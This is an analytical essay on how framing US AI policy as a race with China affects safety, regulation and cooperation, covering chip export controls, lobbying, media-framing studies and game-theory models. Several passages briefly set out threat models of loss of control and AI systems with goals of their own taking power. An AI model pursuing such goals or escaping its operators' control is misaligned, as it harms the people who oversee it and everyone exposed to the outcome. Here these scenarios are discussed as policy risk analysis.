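# Framing AI policy around competition with China: effects on racing, slowing down and cooperation on shared risks

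## The China frame in American AI policy

The China frame is the habit, common among American politicians, officials and companies, of treating artificial intelligence (AI) policy mainly as a contest that the United States must win against China. When a legislator proposes that companies test their models before release, opponents ask whether Chinese developers would catch up in the meantime. When an official proposes to restrict sales of advanced chips, supporters argue that this might delay China by months. Speakers differ on what the two countries are competing for: military power, export markets, control of technical standards, or being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people at most mental work. They usually measure the contest by the lead, which is how far one side's AI capability is ahead of the other's.

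Politicians in both parties describe AI as a race with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both, along with Joe Biden's farewell address, which called for safeguards on AI but insisted that America, not China, must lead. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a committee session that the country was in "an AI arms race with China". Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) described the remark as routine, but reported that another Republican, Blake Moore, had worried that month that the words were losing their impact. Donald Trump was still talking about winning that September, when he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!",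 as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

### What people use the frame for

Opponents of a rule use the frame when they argue that the rule would make the United States lose its lead. Cruz announced his Senate hearing by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Lobbyists who wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down in its race with China. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* collects these and similar remarks. The argument depends on four assumptions, which its users usually don't state in full. The rule must slow American developers meaningfully, Chinese developers must not face a comparable delay, the lost time must determine who leads, and falling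 behind must do more harm than the rule would prevent. Someone who doubts any of these assumptions can believe that the United States is in a race with China and still want the rule. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, left some room for this position when he asked the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

People also use the China frame to argue for restrictions that they say would protect the American lead. The main example is export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, here mainly to China. A newer example is model security. A rival who copies a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, has the model without paying to train it, so a government that cares about the lead has a reason to make companies guard them. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist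 Party held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Rosen (2026), who attended, reports in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by calling chip smuggling a pervasive threat.

Another argument is that the United States should export its technology and standards because it wins if other countries build on its products. David Sacks, who was Trump's White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", from chips and data storage to models, instead of China's. Phenomenal World (2025) dated the turn to around 2025 and saw a commercial motive in it, as American technology firms had reached the limit of what they could earn behind hardware controls and were looking abroad.

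Requests for public money are a large part of how companies use the China frame, and a company can attach them to any of the three arguments.

Wanting the United States to beat China does not settle whether to restrict chip exports, and people who share that goal recommend opposite policies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wants tighter controls and has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers want, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Sacks similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Beijing to have a stronger incentive to make its own.

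Supporters and opponents of chip export controls disagree about what the race is for, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains. If AGI is close, will arrive suddenly, and will give lasting dominance to whoever has it first, then keeping each shipment of chips from China matters and is worth the lost sales. If AGI is far off or will never arrive, as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan held when he called the idea of its imminent arrival "a distraction", then the US and China are competing for market share. The two positions also match commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. But even someone with no stake in either company who wants to beat China would have to settle the question about AGI before deciding which chip exports to license.

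### From the 2017 plan to the 2025 plan

Talk of an AI race with China developed around the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017 with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Researchers in both countries began publishing counts of papers, citations and talent to establish who was ahead. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) reviewed some of this work and questioned whether it was meaningful to treat the two countries as independent competitors, since the counts captured little of what happened within and between their research communities.

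Companies soon began using the comparison to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, the country would "fall behind Chinese competitors". This is an early and clear example of the argument, although the hearing was about a privacy failure that did not involve China.

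Three years later, a commission created by Congress adopted the frame. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, reported in 2021 that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

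In October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The reasoning behind the controls came mainly from outside industry. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traced the idea of computing power as a strategic chokepoint to people who worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, and in particular to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The career of Jason Matheny, one of the officials *Wired* connected with the controls, fits that account. He had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute and then worked at Schmidt's commission. After ChatGPT, senior officials grew more worried about AGI. *Axios* reporters who had spoken to them privately wrote in January 2025 that every such conversation "came back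 to China", a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces at length. Misinformation and lost jobs also came up, but a long way behind.

The boldest proposal came in the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report called on the government to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. No earlier official document in this history had named AGI as the goal of the race or called for the state to run it.

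On the day Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm Washington. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, interpret the remark as a sign of how readily a single chatbot could be treated as a symbol of national decline. Schumer went on to ask for more bipartisan legislation, whereas Sacks said the release proved Trump right to scrap an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies".

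The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It told agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI, above all for the military. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objected that the administration had cast AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Sacks's own definition of winning, which emphasises worldwide adoption, has no obvious finish line.

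### Who promoted it

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim circulated *When the Chips are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the race between the United States and China. Liu presented much of its evidence in Transformer, a publication on AI that Hashim edits. The paper traces how technology companies, investors and their allies invoked China to advance a wide policy agenda, and it identifies several groups with quite different agendas.

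Military suppliers that wanted contracts promoted the China frame. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's second inauguration, he ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, made the same argument. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

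Other companies and investors wanted fewer rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, Meta funded a group that ran advertisements on the same theme.

A third network, strongly influenced by safety concerns, wanted containment. It included Schmidt, the think tank RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded both institutions out of concern about global catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on reaching AGI before the Chinese Communist Party. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy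 companies, chips and data centres.

OpenAI has asked for money, infrastructure and lighter rules at different times. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

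This is good evidence about who used the frame and what they asked for, but much weaker evidence about whether they believed it or whether it changed policy. Liu grants that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and public statements can't show which ones. The Pentagon might have doubled its request anyway after seeing what the models could do. The evidence also covers only cases where companies invoked China, leaving out lobbying that never mentioned it. In one of the cases described, the frame prevailed over a good part of the industry, which doesn't fit a story of industry getting its way. Nvidia opposed the chip controls, and the trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them, but the controls went ahead under Biden.

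The four also have their own views and ties. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had already used a similar method to reach a similar conclusion, that industry and national security figures were using the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules while seeking state support. The agreement between the two teams is some evidence, but both collected quotations, which does not supply the missing comparison.

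### Counting the frame

Several teams have tried to measure how often the frame appears in large bodies of text. An early count was *Mainframes*, published in 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose own role in the story is described above. CSET's researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They marked every passage that presented AI as a competition, whether as an arms race, a new Cold War or a battle for talent. They then sorted each use by whether the writer invoked competition to motivate a change, to explain the state of the world or to criticise the frame itself.

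The number of articles using the frame grew over time, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 because reporting on AI expanded into other subjects. Most uses were explanatory. Uses for motivation and critique grew over time and were more common in Defense One, which prints opinion, than in Reuters. In the United States, people from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department used the frame as motivation most often. These findings agree with *When the Chips are Down* and come from coding a fixed body of text, which guards against selective quotation.

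The 2015 peak is surprising because it came two years before China's plan. Part of the explanation must be that CSET counted more than the China frame. Its count included rivalry between companies and a contest for supremacy in Europe, and outside the United States, the French and Russian governments were the institutions that most often used this wider frame to motivate. The result suggests that the language of races and supremacy was already in use when China became its obvious subject. Because the count was so broad, it does not establish that fear of China was fading after 2015.

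The same team repeated the exercise once, on a much larger scale. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared competition with three other ways of talking about AI (killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work). Competition was the most common of the four, but the data end before the chip controls, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Action Plan. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used manual and automated content analysis to compare how *The Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* portrayed the US-China contest for AI leadership. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed scholars' and policy writers' arguments for and against the Cold War comparison. Claims that the frame has taken over American AI policy since 2022 may well be right, but they rest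 mostly on collected quotations.

### Shared risks and the three charges

The United States and China cannot both lead in AI, but some of its dangers harm both countries whichever is ahead. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or design a biological weapon. Someone who gets that help from an American model can use it against Americans or Chinese people. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Rendall and colleagues worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A state that could direct a superintelligence might dominate every other state, but if nobody could direct it, the winner of the race would be no better off than the loser.

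In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state takes a step for its own safety, a second feels less safe and responds in kind, and the first reads the response as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the chip controls as the start of such a cycle. In its account, Washington tightens controls to preserve its primacy, a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan, and the stakes rise for both. AI may make the dilemma worse than missiles did. Intelligence agencies can count missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so each government has more room to assume the worst.

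Critics make three causal claims against the China frame. Each depends on whether American or Chinese behaviour would be different if Americans argued about AI in other terms.

One criticism of the China frame is that talk of a race makes both sides speed up and take less care over safety. CSET's researchers raised this possibility in 2020. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, a preprint that used language models to score official statements from both sides, offers some indirect support. It found that American rhetoric turned lastingly hostile in March 2018 and Chinese rhetoric in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese posture later, while China's statements about its own strength and interests did not. But the study covers the whole relationship, not AI in particular, and the harder posture may have been a response to tariffs or sanctions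 that accompanied the American statements.

The frame also weakens the case for slowing down, because any delay seems to help China. Vice President JD Vance said that if America paused AI development to work on safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI, moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

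The last criticism is that the frame rules out dialogue on misuse and loss of control, the two subjects the governments have most reason to discuss. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who disagrees with David Sacks on this question, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant said at one of the meetings there that the plan's first line had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

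## The case that the China frame feeds a dangerous race

Critics who say the China frame makes AI more dangerous usually defend one part of the argument and assume the rest. Together, their arguments form a case with four steps.

1. American politicians, officials and company heads talk about AI as a race with China, and people who make decisions come to believe that a race is on.
2. Because they believe it, they do less safety work, remove rules and keep more secrets.
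3. Chinese leaders see this, decide that they can't afford to fall behind, and speed up too.
4. Both countries end up less safe than if neither had raced.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) is an early academic version of this argument. It distinguishes the harm that race talk can do by itself from the harm of an actual race and the harm that could follow if somebody won. Race talk alone might, for example, lead officials to give up a safety rule out of fear of a Chinese project that doesn't exist. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is mainly about such talk. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the story could come true if enough people act on it.

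Other critics concede much more to supporters of racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assume for much of the paper that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They still conclude that racing is against even the likely winner's interest. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, leaves aside whether the race metaphor is accurate and whether cooperation would be better, and asks only whether a country gains security by dropping its AI rules.

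### From talk to belief

Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The remark suggests that invoking China works, but it doesn't show what anyone believes. A lobbyist can cite China in a budget request, and a legislator can vote for the budget, without either expecting China to build AGI.

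A mismatch between American fears and Chinese plans is better evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for it. China's plans were mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Yet the Biden administration reportedly built its chip controls partly to keep an AGI lead over China. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about Chinese policy, American officials probably got the idea of a Chinese sprint to AGI from other Americans. But the officials may also have been planning for what China could do later, as security officials often do, and then the mismatch would be weaker evidence.

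The main reply to the critics is that the United States and China would be rivals in AI whatever words Americans used, so the race talk may be a symptom of the rivalry. The critics concede much of this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in their abstract that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", citing China's announced ambitions for global leadership as an example. The article in The Wire China calls competition between the two countries inevitable for now. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and says only money and physical limits constrain them.

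The critics can answer that rivals may compete in several ways, and that the language used affects which one they choose. A sprint to AGI gives rivals a reason to skip safety tests, while a contest to sell chips and get AI into factories gives them little. So the first step of the critics' argument holds only if the China frame makes Americans believe in a sprint they would not otherwise have believed in.

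American behaviour fits this only partly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves don't think a race to AGI had started by 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many frontier models. Rendall and colleagues were still doubtful in 2026, pointing out that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in a race for dominance. Many American officials evidently believe in some sort of race with China, but most have not acted as though the first country to build AGI would rule the others.

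### From belief to less safety

Racing could make safety research less useful even if a country paid for more of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. In the model, a developer is safe while its capability frontier (how powerful its systems are) stays within its safety range (how powerful a system it could handle safely). Much safety research consists of checking whether it does, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. These checks are of little use unless somebody can stop when a result is bad, and a developer in a race is under pressure not to stop.

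Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of AI systems. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study a generation or use it for safety work before developers replace it.

Other protections depend on politics. Legislatures need time to write laws, and governments need time to negotiate agreements, such as one to keep the loser of a race from starting a war. Better models don't speed this up much. The public also needs to know what developers are doing, and developers who fear being copied have a reason to hide it.

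People who favour racing reply that safety researchers need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so faster progress would speed up safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that even if this is right, it helps only with the technical part of the problem. Another reply, from the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner, is that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would happen, because the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and would then need a government that wanted to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

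It is harder for the critics to show that fear of China is what reduces safety work. American companies already have a reason to hurry because they compete with each other for customers, researchers and investors. According to The Wire China, the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which use the spectre of Chinese AGI as a justification. If so, the companies would probably cut corners on safety whether or not anyone mentioned China, and the harm of the China frame is that it makes governments less willing to stop them. The critics offer no evidence that separates the effect of fear of China from the effect of competition between American companies.

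One example Rendall and colleagues give is the dismissals of early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, targeted federal employees on probation. They say this removed most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. But the cuts applied to everyone on probation, whatever their job, so fear of China can hardly explain them.

### What a country gets for dropping its rules

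In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", which he defines as the belief that a month gained on rivals always does more for a country's safety than oversight could by lowering risks. He says its supporters promise a lasting lead, faster innovation and better security, but that it brings none of these.

His evidence about the lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a more recent example, the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026, which were within a few per cent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. Theft could also shorten a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer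 security, where level five is enough to stop the best-resourced state attackers.

Someone who wants to beat China could take the same numbers as a reason to hurry, because a short delay can erase a small lead. Abiri is right that moving a few months faster achieves little if nothing decisive happens in those months. But those months could matter a great deal if AGI arrives during them and gives its owner lasting power. Lawfare published an argument against this second possibility, on the grounds that military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no point at which somebody has won.

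On innovation, Abiri reports that companies say well-designed rules make development smoother, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He also compares AI with cars, where he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. He notes that reviews of environmental rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness. But a test that a company must pass before it releases a model takes time, and people in a race are worried about delay. We can't use evidence about pollution rules to estimate how long that delay would be.

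His near-term security worries are cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, which spread more easily if governments drop liability rules and requirements to disclose where content came from. Later, AI could help groups with modest resources make biological weapons, just as governments stop testing models and screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, countries that race to AGI without rules may deploy systems that nobody can control. In each case, a country that removes its safeguards exposes itself to danger whether or not China responds, so this part of the case doesn't depend on American rhetoric influencing Chinese leaders.

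This argument has a weakness, which comes from Abiri's own claim that AI capabilities spread fast. If Chinese developers release comparable models within months, an American test protects Americans only for those months. According to the Asia Society essay, a small Chinese model running on an iPhone already performs at about the level of the best models of a year earlier. Such fast spread favours safeguards that work no matter who built the model, such as screening DNA orders, over rules that bind only American developers. It also increases the value of rules that both countries follow.

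### National security and humanity's security

Political scientists say that officials "securitise" an issue when they present it as a security threat, which gives them grounds for exceptional measures. The researchers He and Heeks found that securitisation largely drives the comparison between AI and the Cold War, because officials and commentators see technology with both civilian and military uses as key to national security.

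Some critics object that the China frame puts American security ahead of everyone's. In 2023 a large group of AI experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction would be a disaster for everyone, but an official focused on keeping the lead is worried about a disaster for Americans, and may accept a greater danger to everyone to avoid it. A 2025 paper on superintelligence by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials in an AI race might similarly "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Schmidt and Wang understand the appeal of the China frame, having done a good deal to spread it through the commission on AI and the newspaper advertisement.

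This shows how the China frame could change which risks officials are prepared to take. It is less clear that the frame diverts attention from dangers to humanity, because officials might have paid little attention to them anyway. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. With the chip controls, concerns about China and about dangers to humanity came into government partly through the same people, such as Jason Matheny. Officials who stopped talking about China might turn to jobs or privacy, or lose interest in AI.

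A government could also treat losing control of its AI systems as a national security problem, since it would be one. Critics of the China frame need to show that officials rarely do this when they are also trying to beat China.

### Whether China answers

The critics' case is weakest at its third step, the claim that China responds. Without a Chinese response, the China frame may lead to bad American policy, but not to a race between the two countries.

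Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign each government payoffs that help show how American talk could change what China does. Only the order of the payoffs matters. They start with the payoffs as people who favour racing see them, then lower the value of both countries racing because of the dangers, and then lower the value of racing alone because AGI may not bring a decisive advantage.

| Outcome for one government | As people who favour racing see it | After counting the dangers | After doubting the decisive advantage |
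|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival doesn't | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races, it doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers show a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. If this is the real situation, Chinese leaders would race regardless of American rhetoric.

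From the last column, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a government that races still does as well as one that holds back when its rival holds back, and better when its rival races, so on these payoffs a cautious leader would race. They go on to argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, which make restraint by both sides worth more than being the only one to race. Holding back would then be the better choice when the rival also holds back. They also raise the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's dominance, which could make it right to hold back even against a rival that races.

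If both sides value mutual restraint more than racing while the other holds back, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The critics' argument depends on this condition. American officials who keep talking about dominance could then persuade Chinese leaders that they must race to avoid being dominated, or that an agreement to hold back is hopeless, which would put the two countries in a security dilemma. The LessWrong essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* similarly argues that racing can look worthwhile until one accounts for how others will react. It also presents the opposing view that racing is still America's best bet to make its values prevail, even if rivals respond.

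There is little evidence that Chinese leaders have reacted to American talk in this way. The complaint about the Action Plan at the Shanghai conference is relevant because it came from within China's own debate, but it is one remark. Chip controls drive the cycle that Rhodium Group describes. According to The Wire China, the United States also kept Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Chinese leaders would have noticed these actions even if no American had used the word "race". If the talk helped bring about the controls, as a critic could argue, the Chinese reaction is still evidence mainly against the controls and only indirectly against the talk.

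The critics also say that China isn't racing to AGI, which is in tension with their claim that American talk will make it race. Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017. If China still isn't racing, its leaders may discount the talk or respond to other things. Rendall and colleagues think China could still feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold. That could be true, particularly if AGI comes to look close, but it is still a forecast.

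### Whether both end up worse off

If both countries do race, the argument that they end up in more danger is fairly strong. Rendall and colleagues name three risks: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI. The earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum has a longer list of possible catastrophes:

- AI systems with goals of their own take power.
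- A group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A state attacks its rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand decisions over to AI until they can't take them back.

Solving alignment would address only the first of these. The other four could happen even with AI that does exactly what its users ask, so a country that won the race with a well-behaved AGI would still be in danger. Someone who thinks AI takeover is far-fetched still has to consider the others, because the five rest on different assumptions.

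AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Each nuclear power is deterred from attacking the others partly because it expects their weapons to survive and strike back. AI might help a state find an opponent's submarines, or autonomous weapons might disable the opponent's command systems. A state that feared losing its weapons would have more reason to use them early in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. Leaders might also rely on AI to make decisions so fast that nobody has time to use a hotline.

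Rendall and colleagues are unsure that a race would lead to a deliberate attack. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they compare that situation with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to get past the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Sarah Kreps goes further in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that developing AGI faster could make relations between nuclear powers more stable.

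Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people act out such races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by people who ran the game, reports that states that fell behind often started a conflict near the end to stop a rival from locking in its dominance, even when work on AI safety had gone very well. Players who represented China tended to put alignment first, and the companies generally came across as more irresponsible than either government. These are the organisers' impressions, and players may have learned how a state in an AI race behaves from the stories that the critics complain about.

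The comparison with a world in which neither country races is also useful only if that world is achievable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they argue that nobody can be certain of this and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If they are wrong and China races anyway, an American decision to hold back would leave most of the dangers in place and add the risk of Chinese dominance.

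## The case for writing AI policy around competition with China

People who defend the China frame start with the scenario its critics find hardest to answer, in which the United States holds back and China doesn't. They believe that China is a real rival in AI and that its government would misuse a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the investor Marc Andreessen both hold this view, but Amodei uses it to argue for chip controls, better security and some binding rules for American developers, while Andreessen uses it to argue for as few rules as possible.

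In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a working high-tech surveillance system. Dictators today need police, soldiers and censors, some of whom will refuse an order, but powerful AI could read a whole country's communications, list the disloyal and direct armed drones without their cooperation. Democracies that are strong in AI come second and AI companies fourth. He wants democracies to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

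He also answers people who think the danger is exaggerated. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror with much better AI. Other countries could build defences, but only with AI about as good as the attacker's, and AI that helps design its own successors could let the leading country widen its lead. Even if no country could conquer another, each autocracy could make itself almost impossible to overthrow.

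If the fear is permanent repression inside China, the United States would have to keep Chinese AI below some level of ability, however far ahead American AI was, because a government doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens.

### Plans for an American lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use this advantage to become militarily superior and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same offer served them better than competing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which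 democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from the same year, has a shorter timeline. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected AI systems to then take over AI research, which could speed up progress so much that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He wanted a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power plants, and much stricter security at American AI companies, because he thought China could easily steal their secrets.

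The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American national security interests, regardless of one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. He objected mainly because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition might win the race but lose control of the AGI it built. Amodei also takes loss of control seriously, but he and Tegmark disagree about whether a lead makes it less likely.

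### A lead as time for caution

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about two possible futures, agrees with critics that a close race discourages both safety testing and regulation. But it concludes that the United States should widen its lead, not that Americans should stop talking about a race, as the critics do. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that China would not match an American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use that time to set rules for the technology.

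The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety. In Anthropic's good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. But a country that stopped for six months to test its models would probably see its lead shrink, so the scenario describes a United States that has kept its lead without using it for safety. Aschenbrenner's reasoning makes such a pause even harder, because if a few months could decide who dominates the world, a leader needs to be very sure that it has months to spare. Anthropic puts the present lead at several months or more and says that such estimates are "necessarily uncertain".

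A lead over China would also not reduce competition between American companies. In the good scenario, a handful of them are at the frontier, presumably as close together as they are now. A law that bound all of them could relieve that pressure, but the paper doesn't recommend one. It recommends that the government close gaps in the chip controls, stop Chinese developers from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad. None of these would make an American developer more careful. Anthropic did ask for rules on testing a month later, so it evidently wants both. But a government could follow every recommendation in the paper and still use none of its lead to improve safety. Researchers have built simple race models to study whether leaders with a bigger margin take more care.

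### Chips, copying and security

Supporters of chip controls and model security say these measures reduce danger directly, even if nobody uses the resulting lead well. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes a January 2025 essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China couldn't get those chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least temporarily (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only four per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

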